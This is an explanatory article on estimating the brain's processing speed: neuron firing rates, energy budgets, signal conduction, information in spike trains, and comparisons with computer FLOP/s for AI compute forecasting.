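# How fast the human brain processes information, and how it compares with computers

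## What it means to measure the brain's speed

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its fast electrical signals, and these cells meet at between 10^14 and 10^15 junctions. Ever since engineers began building electronic computers, people have tried to estimate how fast the brain processes information, usually to compare it with a machine. Their estimates range from 10 bits per second to more than 10^20 operations per second, mostly because people measured different things and called all of them speed.

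Much of the recent interest comes from people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI). Knowing how much computation it takes to do what a brain does would help them estimate when computers will provide that much. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) investigated the question for this reason on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. John von Neumann, the mathematician who laid out the design that most computers still follow, compared brains with computers decades earlier in *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), written for a lecture series at Yale. He was too ill to give the lectures in the spring of 1956, and his unfinished manuscript was published in May 1958, after his death (University of St Andrews, *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*). The evidence now includes recordings from living neurons,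 timings of people as they read and type, counts of the junctions between neurons, simulations of neural tissue, machines that do the work of one part of the brain, and the physics of the brain's energy supply.

### One signal, from cell to cell

A typical neuron has a cell body, branching extensions called dendrites that receive most of its signals, and one long extension called the axon that carries its own signals away. Pumps in the membrane enclosing the cell keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions different inside and outside. This difference produces a voltage, usually about −70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) when the neuron is at rest.

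When signals arriving on the dendrites push this voltage up to a threshold, usually near −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps and falls back within about a millisecond. This pulse is called a spike, or action potential. It is nearly the same whatever triggers it, which is why von Neumann thought the nervous system looked digital at first sight. At any moment, an axon either carries a pulse or doesn't, like a 1 or a 0.

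The spike travels down the axon, which splits into branches. Each branch ends at a synapse, a junction where a very thin gap separates it from another cell. At most synapses the spike goes no further. Its arrival lets calcium into the tip of the axon, and the calcium can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the second neuron, usually on a dendrite. This opens channels that shift the second neuron's voltage slightly, towards the threshold at some synapses and away from it at others. If enough shifts towards the threshold occur close together, the second neuron produces a spike of its own.

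A synapse's weight is how much one spike arriving there is expected to raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. In a very simple model, a neuron adds up the weights of the synapses where spikes have just arrived and fires if the total reaches its threshold. If the threshold is 1, spikes at synapses with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2 add up to 0.7, so the neuron doesn't fire. One more spike at a synapse with a weight of 0.3 would make it fire. Weights change with the past activity of the two cells that the synapse connects. Neuroscientists call this synaptic plasticity and consider it one of the ways the brain learns.

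A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The brain has at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, so a single spike can cause thousands of synaptic events, and many estimates of the brain's computation begin by counting them. These counts leave out the current that some neurons pass directly to their neighbours and some chemicals that spread over whole groups of cells. They also leave out the brain's other cells, which are about as numerous as its neurons and may help process information too.

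### How long a step takes

Speed can mean the time between a cause and its effect. For neurons, the natural unit is the millisecond, but the measured time depends on which event is chosen as the end point.

Von Neumann estimated that a neuron produces a spike a few ten-thousandths of a second after one arrives at its synapse, then takes about 15 milliseconds to recover before it can respond normally again. He thought the recovery time mattered more for a comparison with machines, since a machine can't reuse a part that hasn't reset. But he acknowledged that an unusually strong stimulus can produce another spike after about 5 milliseconds. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch also reported that nerve cells sometimes carry trains of 200 pulses per second, or one every 5 milliseconds.

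The vacuum tubes and transistors of the 1950s took between a millionth and a ten-millionth of a second to respond and recover. Von Neumann concluded that they were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons, while McCulloch put the ratio at about a thousand. The two may agree about the biology, because using von Neumann's shorter time for a neuron and leaving out its recovery lowers his ratio to between a few hundred and a few thousand.

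A machine made of slow parts can still be fast if it has enough of them. Von Neumann assumed that the brain has 10^10 neurons (too few by almost a factor of ten) and uses about 10 watts, or a billionth of a watt per neuron. A transistor of his day used about a tenth of a watt and a vacuum tube 5 to 10 watts. The neuron therefore had an advantage in energy use of a factor of 10^8 to 10^9, and a separate calculation gave it the same advantage in volume. After allowing for the neuron's slower speed, he estimated that neurons performed about 10,000 times as many actions per second as electronic parts with the same total volume or energy use.

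He distrusted that last figure himself, for a reason that still applies. Some steps need the results of earlier steps, and a million slow parts working in parallel can't shorten such a sequence. He also doubted that the neuron was the right thing to count. If a neuron responds to particular combinations of synapses and not just to the number of spikes that arrive, the synapse is the better unit, and he thought this alone could raise the count of active parts by a factor of 10 to 100. The ratios describe the electronics of the 1950s and are long out of date, but the question of which part of the brain to compare with which part of a machine is still open.

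### Bits per second and operations per second

Speed can also mean how much information a signal conveys in a given time. Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true, such as the result of a fair coin toss. With N equally likely possibilities, the amount is log₂ N bits, so a decimal digit, with ten possible values, carries about 3.32 bits, and an eight-digit number carries about 27. When some possibilities are more likely than others, the average amount of information is lower.

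An information rate measures how fast one thing conveys information about another, such as a train of spikes about a flickering light or a typist's keystrokes about the text. Von Neumann made a rough estimate of the brain's input rate. He assumed that each nerve cell takes in about 14 distinct impressions per second, counted each as one bit, treated all 10^10 cells as sense receptors, and arrived at 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second. Treating every cell as a receptor is very generous, since most neurons in the brain receive their signals from other neurons. The figure also covers only the brain's input, not what the brain does with it. Carlsmith's survey of earlier estimates nevertheless lists it beside figures in calculations per second and FLOP/s, which measure computation.

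Those other figures measure the work a machine does between input and output. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two floating-point numbers. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, made up of some digits and a power. For example, multiplying 2.5 × 10^3 by 4 × 10^2 to get 10^6 is one FLOP. FLOPs measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of FLOPs per second.

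A computer can perform many operations to produce very few bits of output. For example, it can test whether 15,485,863 is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 to 3,935, the last whole number below its square root. None of the 3,934 divisions comes out even, so the number is prime. If the test takes one second, the computer has performed nearly 4,000 operations per second but output at most one bit. Similarly, the number on a pocket calculator's eight-digit display carries no more than about 27 bits, however long the calculator has been working.

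Programs that recognise images perform many operations for each bit they put out. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates that classifying one picture with the program EfficientNet-B2 takes about 10^9 FLOPs. The program picks one of 1,000 categories, which is at most 10 bits. At ten pictures per second, it needs 10^10 FLOP/s and puts out at most 100 bits per second, or one bit per hundred million operations. A telephone cable, by contrast, can carry a great many bits without doing any arithmetic on them.

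Bits per second therefore can't be converted into operations per second at a fixed rate. A small computer couldn't necessarily do what a human brain does, even if people act on only about 10 bits per second, as one well-known estimate has it. Calculating the brain's operations per second from the number of its parts and the time each takes to act also requires deciding how many arithmetic operations each action counts as.

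### What "the FLOP/s of the brain" could mean

The speed of a computer chip has a clear meaning. The Nvidia V100, a graphics processor that Carlsmith uses as his standard example, performs up to 10^14 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and an engineer can check this by counting its arithmetic units and how often each one operates. A brain has no such units. Ions cross its membranes and chemicals cross the gaps between its cells, and these processes need not resemble the multiplication of two floating-point numbers. A FLOP/s figure for the brain therefore has to refer to a computer that does the brain's job.

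To measure the brain's speed, one has to define the job it does. Carlsmith defines it by inputs and outputs, so that a system matches the brain if it can perform any cognitive task that the brain can, in the time allowed. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, and reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a competent review within a week. It doesn't matter how the system does the task, and whether it is conscious is a separate question.

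He explains what an estimate can show by comparing it with building a bridge. Suppose you want to bridge the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only bridge you know of is an old one made of steel. You can study it and work out how many bricks it would take to do what the steel does. If the work is sound, you might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not that you need that many. A cleverer design might use far fewer, and you can't learn how many fewer by studying the old bridge.

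Most estimates taken from the brain are of this kind. They give an amount of computation that would be enough if the computer also had the right software, enough memory and the ability to move data quickly enough. The minimum amount is much harder to find, because it depends on every possible way of doing the tasks, including ways nobody has thought of. It also depends on what else the machine has. With an absurdly large memory, a computer could look up a stored response to every possible input and do almost no arithmetic, so Carlsmith assumes a memory that is adequate but not unrealistically large.

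Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, thought the two amounts might be closer together than the bridge suggests. He expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, no design could do those tasks much more efficiently, and a sound estimate from the brain would be close to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and it's not obvious how to test it without knowing the best possible method.

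Others ask how much computation it takes to do the tasks in the way the brain does them. The question doesn't specify how closely a computer must imitate the brain. A simulation of every molecule would surely qualify, but it would surely include more detail than necessary. It is less clear whether a program would qualify if it kept the brain's division of labour between its left and right halves but used the most efficient method available within each half, even if biology doesn't work that way. Carlsmith found no principled place to draw the line. The same problem arises with computer chips. Engineers fully understand the design of the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor that can run the video game *Donkey Kong*. But playing the game "the way the 6502 does it" could mean imitating each transistor, each logic gate, or only the overall layout of the processor. All three are correct descriptions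 of the chip, but each takes a different amount of computation to imitate.

The remaining measure is the brain's supposed equivalent in FLOP/s, a figure comparable to the V100's 10^14. This figure has no definite value until one specifies what the equivalent computation must achieve, just as one can't say how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge without saying what the bricks are supposed to do. Carlsmith offers a useful check on proposed definitions, which he credits to Christiano. A definition applied to a chip should give the number of operations the chip actually performs. Counting the operations needed to simulate every transistor in a V100 fails this check badly, because it gives far more than 10^14 FLOP/s. Since that method is wrong for a chip whose speed is known, it is a poor guide to the speed of the brain.

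A forecaster would most like to know how much computation the first system that people manage to build will need, and none of these amounts quite measures that. It depends on which training methods people find, and on how much data and computing power they can use in the search. An amount of computation shown to be enough in principle could be available for decades before anyone knew how to use it.

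## Recordings of how often neurons fire and how fast signals travel

Neuroscientists can directly measure a neuron's firing rate, which is the number of spikes it produces per second, and the time its signals take to reach other cells. A neuron that spikes five times a second fires at 5 hertz (Hz). Counting spikes is difficult because most neurons fire rarely, and the most common recording methods tend to miss the ones that fire least.

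### How researchers record spikes

Most recordings from living brains use extracellular electrodes, fine contacts that sit near neurons without entering them. A spike in a nearby neuron changes the voltage at the contact by a fraction of a millivolt. One contact usually picks up several neurons, so researchers must work out which spikes came from which cell, a step called spike sorting. A program groups the spikes by shape, and a person checks the groups. In *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions*, researchers sampled the voltage at 384 contacts 30,000 times per second. After sorting, they merged duplicate groups and threw out any with mixed shapes, unstable firing or spikes too close together in time to come from one neuron.

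A neuron that fires rarely gives the program few pulses to group, and a silent one goes undetected. Researchers sometimes also remove the quietest cells on purpose. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* used recordings of up to nearly 3,000 mouse neurons at a time and excluded any that fired less than once per 100 seconds. Excluding these neurons raises the average firing rate, though it may be sensible for many purposes.

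In patch-clamp recording, a researcher presses a glass pipette against a neuron until the membrane seals to its tip, then breaks through the membrane to measure the voltage inside. This method catches every spike and works as well on silent neurons as on active ones, but researchers can record only one or a few cells at a time. They often patch cells in slices of tissue kept alive in a dish. These cells have lost most of their usual inputs, so the recordings can show how fast a neuron is able to fire but not how often it fires in a working brain.

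Calcium imaging uses a dye or an engineered protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters a neuron, as happens during a spike. Researchers can watch thousands of cells through a microscope, including cells that don't fire. However, the glow usually outlasts the spike by a substantial fraction of a second, so spikes in quick succession blur together, and the glow from a single spike may be too faint to detect. The method also works best near the brain's surface, and nearly all the evidence from it comes from animals.

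Recordings of single neurons in people come mainly from patients who need brain surgery or monitoring for epilepsy. *Human neuronal firing varies with the frequency of local field potential oscillations* used data from 19 such patients, whose doctors had placed the electrodes where they hoped to find the source of the seizures. Neither the patients nor the recorded neurons were therefore a random sample.

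Surgeons have also begun using Neuropixels, thin silicon probes with hundreds of contacts. *Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges* describes recordings from awake patients with epilepsy, made with 384 contacts spread over 7.66 millimetres of each probe, in tissue that the surgeons were going to remove anyway. Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow*, recorded from six patients in the United Kingdom who were having a tube fitted to drain fluid from the brain. The recording added 30 minutes to the operation, and the team recorded from up to 146 separate neurons as it solved its technical problems.

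Recording from more contacts doesn't remove the bias towards active cells. *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode* reused Neuropixels recordings from one anaesthetised patient and one awake patient, and excluded a third patient because the recording contained so little spiking. This did no harm to a study of electrode spacing, but an average firing rate calculated from the remaining patients would leave out the quietest recording.

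### Maximum and average rates

The fastest neurons in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, are probably its fast-spiking cells, which inhibit their neighbours. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, recorded from 92 of these cells in brain slices from 24 surgical patients, 22 of whom had epilepsy. They injected half-second pulses of current, increasing the strength until the spikes became too small to count. The cells' maximum firing rates averaged 338 Hz and ranged from 191 to 641 Hz. In the fastest cell, the shortest gap between two spikes was just over a millisecond, far less than the 5 to 15 milliseconds that von Neumann allowed for a neuron to recover. Cells from patients without epilepsy gave similar results, but there were only 13 such cells.

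These maxima don't show how fast ordinary neurons fire. Fast-spiking cells make up between a third and 40% of the cortex's inhibitory neurons, or perhaps one in twenty of all its neurons. Pyramidal cells, the most common type, can't fire as fast. *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons* reports that in brain slices from young epilepsy patients, pyramidal cells responded reliably to 20 pulses per second but fired less than the stimulation rate at 50 or 100, while fast-spiking cells kept up at all these rates. Even fast-spiking cells don't normally fire near their limit. *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* cites three sets of recordings in which fast-spiking cells of the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, averaged about 10 Hz in resting monkeys.

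In living animals, most neurons average between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second (Hz). *The Log-Dynamic Brain* (Buzsáki and Mizuseki, 2014) reviews evidence that these rates roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) fits a slightly different curve, but also reports a few very active neurons and many slow ones. In such a population, the mean can be far above the rate of a typical neuron. If nine neurons fire at 0.1 Hz and one fires at 10 Hz, the mean is about 1.1 Hz, eleven times the typical rate, and the fastest neuron produces more than 90% of the spikes.

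One explanation for the skew is that a neuron's firing rate rises more and more steeply as its input increases. For example, if each additional unit of input doubles the rate, and the inputs to different neurons form a bell curve, their rates will form a lognormal distribution. *Lognormal firing rate distribution reveals prominent fluctuation–driven regime in spinal motor networks* reports voltages and response curves in the spinal cord with roughly the shapes this explanation requires, but does not establish how much of the difference between neurons it accounts for.

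The skew makes electrode bias more serious. Shoham, O'Connor and Segev (2006), in *How Silent Is the Brain*, compared how many neurons an electrode should detect with how many researchers find. For example, an electrode can pick out cells up to roughly a twentieth of a millimetre away. At 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a typical figure for human cortex, a sphere of that radius contains about 20 neurons, but sorting often yields only a few. The missing cells might be silent, damaged by the electrode, or too hard for the sorting program to tell apart. Barth and Poulet (2012), in *Experimental Evidence for Sparse Firing in the Neocortex*, drew on patch-clamp and imaging studies, which can detect silent cells and also pointed to low firing rates.

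*Neuron firing rates in humans*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, estimates that around 90% of neurons are silent and suggests dividing many recorded averages by ten. This seems a reasonable rough correction for extracellular recordings, but it shouldn't be applied to averages that already include silent cells.

### What the brain's energy supply allows

Energy use provides a check that doesn't depend on which cells an electrode happens to record from. Every spike lets ions leak across membranes, and the neuron pumps them back using energy from ATP, the molecule that fuels most of a cell's work. One can work out how many spikes the tissue can sustain from how much ATP each spike uses and how much the tissue can supply.

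*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimates how rodent brains use their signalling energy. At an average firing rate of 4 Hz, 47% goes to spikes, 34% to the currents that spikes cause in receiving neurons and 13% to maintaining the resting voltage. According to BioNumbers' *Specific energy usage in neocortex*, the budget at that rate comes to 30 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute. The measured figure for rats is 33 to 50, so the budget is plausible, but the 4 Hz rate was an assumption, not a result.

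Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, reversed the calculation for humans, working out the firing rate from the energy supply. He scaled up the rodent figures for energy use because human neurons have longer branches and more synapses (about 17,500 per neuron), and estimated that one spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP. Just over half of this energy goes to currents in the receiving neurons, and most of the rest goes to carrying the spike along the axon.

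The human cortex weighs about 475 grams on Lennie's figures. Its measured use of glucose supplies about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP per minute. Half of that, 1.7 × 10^21, runs the pumps that move sodium and potassium ions. Lennie estimated that maintaining the resting voltages of neurons and their supporting cells takes 1.3 × 10^21, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes. The pumps use 2.2 × 10^9 molecules per spike, and the cortex has 1.9 × 10^10 neurons, so the average rate is

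(3.9 × 10^20 ÷ 60) ÷ (2.2 × 10^9) ÷ (1.9 × 10^10) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second.

Lennie estimates that cortical neurons fire on average once every six seconds. At that average, only one cortical neuron in 312 could carry a strong signal at any moment, and only if all the others were silent. Lennie takes a strong signal to be 10 spikes in a fifth of a second. An average of 1.8 spikes per second would require more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 spikes per second would require more than the whole body uses.

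The inputs are uncertain, and Lennie recalculated the rate after changing them one at a time:

| Changed input | Average rate (Hz) |
|---|---|
| Ion pumps use 40% of the ATP, instead of 50% | 0.02 |
| Ion pumps use 60% | 0.30 |
| Glucose use is 50% higher | 0.51 |
| Synapses fail to transmit 20% of spikes, instead of 50% | 0.12 |
| Synapses fail to transmit 80% | 0.24 |
| Half as many neurons per unit volume | 0.23 |
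| Myelin, a fatty insulation, covers all axons within the cortex | 0.18 |

Lennie concluded that no single uncertainty matters much. Every rate in the table is well below 1 Hz, but varying the pumps' share of energy alone changes the estimated rate by a factor of 15, because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. When he set five inputs at once to values that favour more spikes, he got 0.94 Hz.

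A cruder calculation avoids the subtraction. If the cortex used all its ATP for spikes and none for maintaining resting voltages or keeping its cells alive, its neurons could fire at an average of about 1.2 Hz, given Lennie's estimate of the energy used per spike. A much higher average would require a larger energy supply or spikes that use less energy.

Spikes seem to use less energy than Lennie assumed. The older budgets took the least sodium that could produce a spike and multiplied it by four, a factor that came from the squid giant axon. In *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) replaced the four with 1.24, using measurements from mammalian cortical neurons. In their rodent budget, the share of signalling energy that goes to spikes themselves fell from 47% to 21%. But the same correction to Lennie's figures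 raises his average firing rate only from 0.16 to about 0.22 Hz, because most of the energy needed for a spike is used at the synapses. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* adds that the budgets may have underestimated the energy used to recycle the packets that hold neurotransmitter.

A larger doubt concerns the scaling from rats to people. Lennie assumed that a human neuron uses 3.3 times as much energy per spike as a rat neuron, and 2.6 times as much to maintain its resting voltage. With the rat's figures for both, his method gives a firing rate of about 1.6 Hz. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. But a human neuron could use the same total energy on fewer spikes that each take more. MIT News also reported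 evidence that human neurons have an unusually low density of ion channels for their size, so they could use less energy than scaling from other animals suggests. Still, their longer branches and additional synapses must use some extra energy, so 1.6 Hz is probably too high.

Other ways of dividing up the energy also give rates nearer to 1 Hz. In *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function*, Yu, Herman and colleagues (2018) combined an energy budget with measurements of how quickly the awake cortex uses glutamate, its main excitatory neurotransmitter. They estimated about 1.2 Hz in people, roughly a quarter of the rate in rats. *The restless brain* cites estimates that 60–80% of the brain's energy goes to signalling that spikes set off, although it advises caution about them. Lennie's figure for the cortex was 13%. If the share there were 60–80%, his estimate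 of the energy used per spike would imply an average rate of 0.7 to 1 Hz.

An average of around 1 Hz therefore seems more likely than 0.16 Hz, and 10 Hz looks very hard to sustain. But these figures apply only to the cortex, which has less than a quarter of the brain's neurons. Most of the others are granule cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Howarth and colleagues used an estimated rate of 3 Hz for granule cells and 50 Hz for the much rarer Purkinje cells, which carry the cerebellar cortex's output. A whole-brain calculation that multiplies firing rates by numbers of synapses has to allow for these differences.

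### How fast signals travel

The speed of a nerve signal has to be measured separately from the firing rate. Hermann von Helmholtz measured it in 1849 and 1850, though his teacher, Johannes Müller, had doubted that anyone ever would. Using a frog's leg muscle and the nerve attached to it, he stimulated the nerve close to the muscle, then farther away, and measured how much longer the muscle took to contract the second time. The muscle's own delay was the same both times, so the difference was the time the signal took to travel the additional distance. He divided that distance by the additional time and got about 27 metres per second, less than a tenth of the speed of sound.

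A spike's speed depends mostly on the axon's thickness and on whether it has myelin. The thickest myelinated axons in the body carry spikes at around 100 metres per second, while thin ones without myelin carry them at about 1 metre per second or less. A spike travelling at 10 metres per second takes 10 milliseconds to cover 10 centimetres of brain. A spike travelling at 0.3 metres per second along a fine axon within the cortex takes about 3 milliseconds to cover 1 millimetre. An electrical signal in a cable covers 10 centimetres in about half a billionth of a second.

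At a synapse, the release of neurotransmitter and the opening of channels typically add another 0.5 to 1 millisecond. The receiving neuron then has to reach its threshold. *Is there a signal in the noise?* (Shadlen and Newsome, 1995) describes cortical neurons as combining their inputs over about 7 to 20 milliseconds. A neuron can respond sooner if many inputs arrive together. One step from neuron to neuron can therefore take from a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds.

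Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System*, tested how quickly a whole chain of such steps can work. They showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to release a button if the picture contained an animal. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the combined electrical activity of many neurons. The signals for pictures with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared, long before most people had moved their hands.

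Pictures of animals might also differ from other pictures in simple features such as colour or texture, and the brain could respond to those without recognising anything. To test this, VanRullen and Thorpe (2001), in *The Time Course of Visual Processing*, used the same pictures as targets in one task and as non-targets in another. Differences between the pictures themselves affected brain signals after about 75 to 80 milliseconds, and whether a picture was a target affected them at about 150 milliseconds. Johnson and Olshausen (2003), in *Timecourse of Neural Signatures of Object Recognition*, argued that the signal tied to recognition arises at varying times between about 150 and 300 milliseconds. If signals pass through about ten stages in 150 milliseconds, each stage has only about 15 milliseconds, enough time for a neuron firing at 100 Hz to produce one or two spikes.

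### A hundred steps in half a second

Feldman and Ballard (1982), in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*, used this kind of timing to argue that the brain must do a great deal of work in parallel at each step. Neurons take a few milliseconds to act, but people can recognise a face or understand a word in a few hundred milliseconds. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, an act that lasts half a second has time for at most 100 steps in a row. A conventional program might run millions of instructions in sequence to do the same thing, so the brain can't be running such a program one neuron at a time.

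The figure of 100 depends on what counts as a step. At 20 milliseconds per step, only 25 would fit into half a second, while at 1 millisecond, 500 would. Parts of a single neuron may also carry out several operations before it fires, which would lengthen the sequence without adding any spikes. But it's hard to see how such changes could turn hundreds of steps into millions. The argument is strongest for quick acts such as recognising a picture. Someone who spends an hour on a proof could still go through a very long sequence of steps.

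### Comparing neurons with a processor's clock

A computer processor has a clock whose regular ticks coordinate its parts. A 3-gigahertz clock ticks 3 billion times per second. That is about 9 million times the maximum firing rate of an average human fast-spiking cell, and 3 billion times a firing rate of 1 Hz. People often cite ratios like these to show how slow the brain is.

However, a firing rate isn't a clock speed. As Carlsmith notes, the brain has no standard clock, and neurons don't have to fire at set times. A neuron that averages one spike every six seconds can still respond to a sudden input within milliseconds. People can recognise an animal in 150 milliseconds, which would be impossible if each step took six seconds. A neuron's response time is therefore better for comparing serial speed, which is how quickly a system can perform steps that depend on one another. Computers are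 far faster on this measure too, since a 3-gigahertz processor completes 15 million clock cycles in 5 milliseconds.

This advantage doesn't measure how much total work the brain or the processor does. Even at Lennie's low average of 0.16 Hz, the neurons of the cortex together produce about 3 billion spikes per second, equal to the processor's clock rate, and each spike affects thousands of synapses. Clock speed is a poor measure of total work for chips as well. The V100 graphics processor ticks only about 1.5 billion times per second, but it can perform more than 60,000 floating-point operations per tick because its thousands of arithmetic units work in parallel.

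A faster clock also does not guarantee that a computer will finish a task sooner. Suppose a processor running at 3 billion ticks per second had to simulate everything the brain's neurons do in 5 milliseconds. It would match the brain's speed if this took 15 million ticks, but would be a thousand times slower if it took 15 billion.

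## Measurements of the information in spikes and synapses

The information a neuron's spikes carry depends on more than its firing rate. A neuron that fires at a steady 50 Hz whatever happens conveys nothing about the outside world, while one that fires once a second may convey several bits with each spike. Neuroscientists measure how much a neuron conveys using information theory, which Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published in 1948.

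### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how unpredictable a signal is. If a signal can take several forms, and form i occurs with probability pᵢ, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The average information in a signal is found by multiplying the bits gained from each form it can take by how often that form occurs, then adding the results. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 Hz and an experimenter divides time into 5-millisecond bins. Each bin has a 5% chance of containing a spike, and observing one gives 4.3 bits. It has a 95% chance of being empty, and observing that gives 0.07 bits. The average is 0.29 bits per bin, or about 57 bits per second. No neuron can convey more at this firing rate and resolution, because any regular pattern in its spikes would make them more predictable.

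Most neurons convey less than this maximum, since some of their variability is noise. Mutual information is what remains after subtracting the noise:

I(stimulus; response) = H(response) − H(response | stimulus).

The first term is the total entropy of the response. The second, called the noise entropy, is the unpredictability that remains when the stimulus is known. If the same picture always produced exactly the same spikes, the noise entropy would be zero and the information would equal the total entropy. If the spikes did not depend on the picture, the two terms would be equal and the information would be zero.

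### The direct method

*Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains* (Strong, Koberle and colleagues, 1998) describes what neuroscientists call the direct method, which measures both terms without assuming what the neuron responds to or which features of its spike train matter.

The experimenter shows an animal a long, varied stimulus, divides the recording into short bins, and writes 1 for a bin with a spike and 0 for an empty one. Several bins in a row make a "word", such as 00100. The frequencies of the words in the whole recording give the total entropy. The experimenter then shows the same stretch of stimulus many times and compares the words that begin at the same moment in each repeat. Differences between these words are noise, since the stimulus is the same. Averaging their entropy over all moments gives the noise entropy.

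For example, take words of two 5-millisecond bins. Suppose that at half of the moments in the stimulus, the neuron stays silent on every repeat, giving the word 00. At the other half it always fires once, but the spike is equally likely to fall in the first bin (10) or the second (01). Over the whole recording, 00 makes up half the words, and 10 and 01 a quarter each. The total entropy is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

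The noise entropy is 0 at the silent moments and 1 bit at the others, for an average of 0.5. The neuron therefore conveys 1 bit per word, which is 100 bits per second if successive words are independent. It fires 50 times a second, so each spike carries 2 bits on average.

The result can depend on the width of the bins, so an information rate means little without the time resolution of the measurement. With a single bin of 10 milliseconds, the experimenter would see only whether the neuron fired. The total entropy would be 1 bit and the noise entropy 0. The information would still be 1 bit, because the exact timing of the spike was random. But if half of the active moments always produced 10 and the other half always produced 01, the narrow bins would show 1.5 bits per word with no noise, and the wide bin would miss a third of that information.

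Too little data usually makes the estimate of information too high. If the experimenter in the first example had only two repeats, both spikes at an active moment would fall in the same bin half the time, and in those cases the timing would look perfectly reliable. The estimated noise entropy would average 0.25 bits instead of 0.5, and the estimated information would be 1.25 bits instead of 1. With only one repeat, no noise would be visible, and the experimenter would count all 1.5 bits as information.

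Longer words make this problem much worse. Strong and colleagues considered a neuron firing at about 40 Hz, with 3-millisecond bins and 100-millisecond words. Such a neuron can produce around 200,000 different words with reasonable probability, so more than three hours of recording might be needed to see each one once. Short words avoid this problem but miss patterns that stretch across several words.

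They dealt with both problems by extrapolating. They calculated the entropy from different fractions of the data, fitted a curve to the results, and used it to estimate the entropy with unlimited data. They did the same for longer and longer words. As a check, they counted how often two randomly chosen words were identical. With N equally likely words, this happens on average once in N tries, and in general the entropy can't be lower than −log₂ of the probability of a match. For words of about 100 milliseconds, the uncorrected estimate fell below this limit, so they knew it had become unreliable.

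### A neuron that detects motion in the fly

Strong and colleagues applied the method to H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that responds to horizontal motion and helps the fly control its flight. Flies suit this work because researchers can record from H1 for many hours. They held a fly still in front of a screen showing vertical stripes that moved randomly left and right.

At a resolution of 3 milliseconds, the total entropy of H1's spikes was 157 bits per second. About half of this was noise, which left 78 ± 5 bits per second of information about the motion, or 1.8 bits per spike. As the experimenters narrowed the time bins from 800 milliseconds to 2, the entropy rose about 40-fold and the information stayed close to half of it, reaching 90 bits per second. The timing of the spikes, to within a few milliseconds, therefore carried information that their number alone did not. *Neural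 coding of a natural stimulus ensemble* reports information at a resolution finer than a millisecond when the stimulus is more natural.

H1 is an unusually convenient cell to study, but the amount of information it carries per spike is not exceptional. Strong and colleagues also analysed three minutes of recordings from a motion-sensitive cell in a monkey's visual cortex and found about 2 bits per spike when they divided time into 5-millisecond bins.

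### From guinea pig retina to human eye

The retina is a good place to scale up from single cells, because everything the eye sends to the brain leaves through the axons of its ganglion cells, which form the optic nerve. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded from 173 identified ganglion cells in guinea pig retinas. They showed the retinas films that imitated what an eye sees when it jumps to a new target, when the animal moves, when an object moves, and when the eye trembles while looking at one spot. They repeated each 20- to 27-second film 60 to 100 times and used the direct method with 5-millisecond bins.

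The cells belonged to seven types. Four types were "brisk" cells, which respond to light or dark with either a short burst or longer firing. Two types responded to particular directions of motion, and one to edges within a small area. Average information rates for the types ranged from 6 to 13 bits per second, and depended more on the type of cell than on the film. All the types used roughly the same share of their capacity, which is the most information a neuron could convey at its firing rate. Noise took up about 65% of this capacity and regular patterns in the spikes another 9%, leaving 26% for information. Cells with low firing rates carried up to about 3.5 bits per spike, and the most active cells carried about 1.

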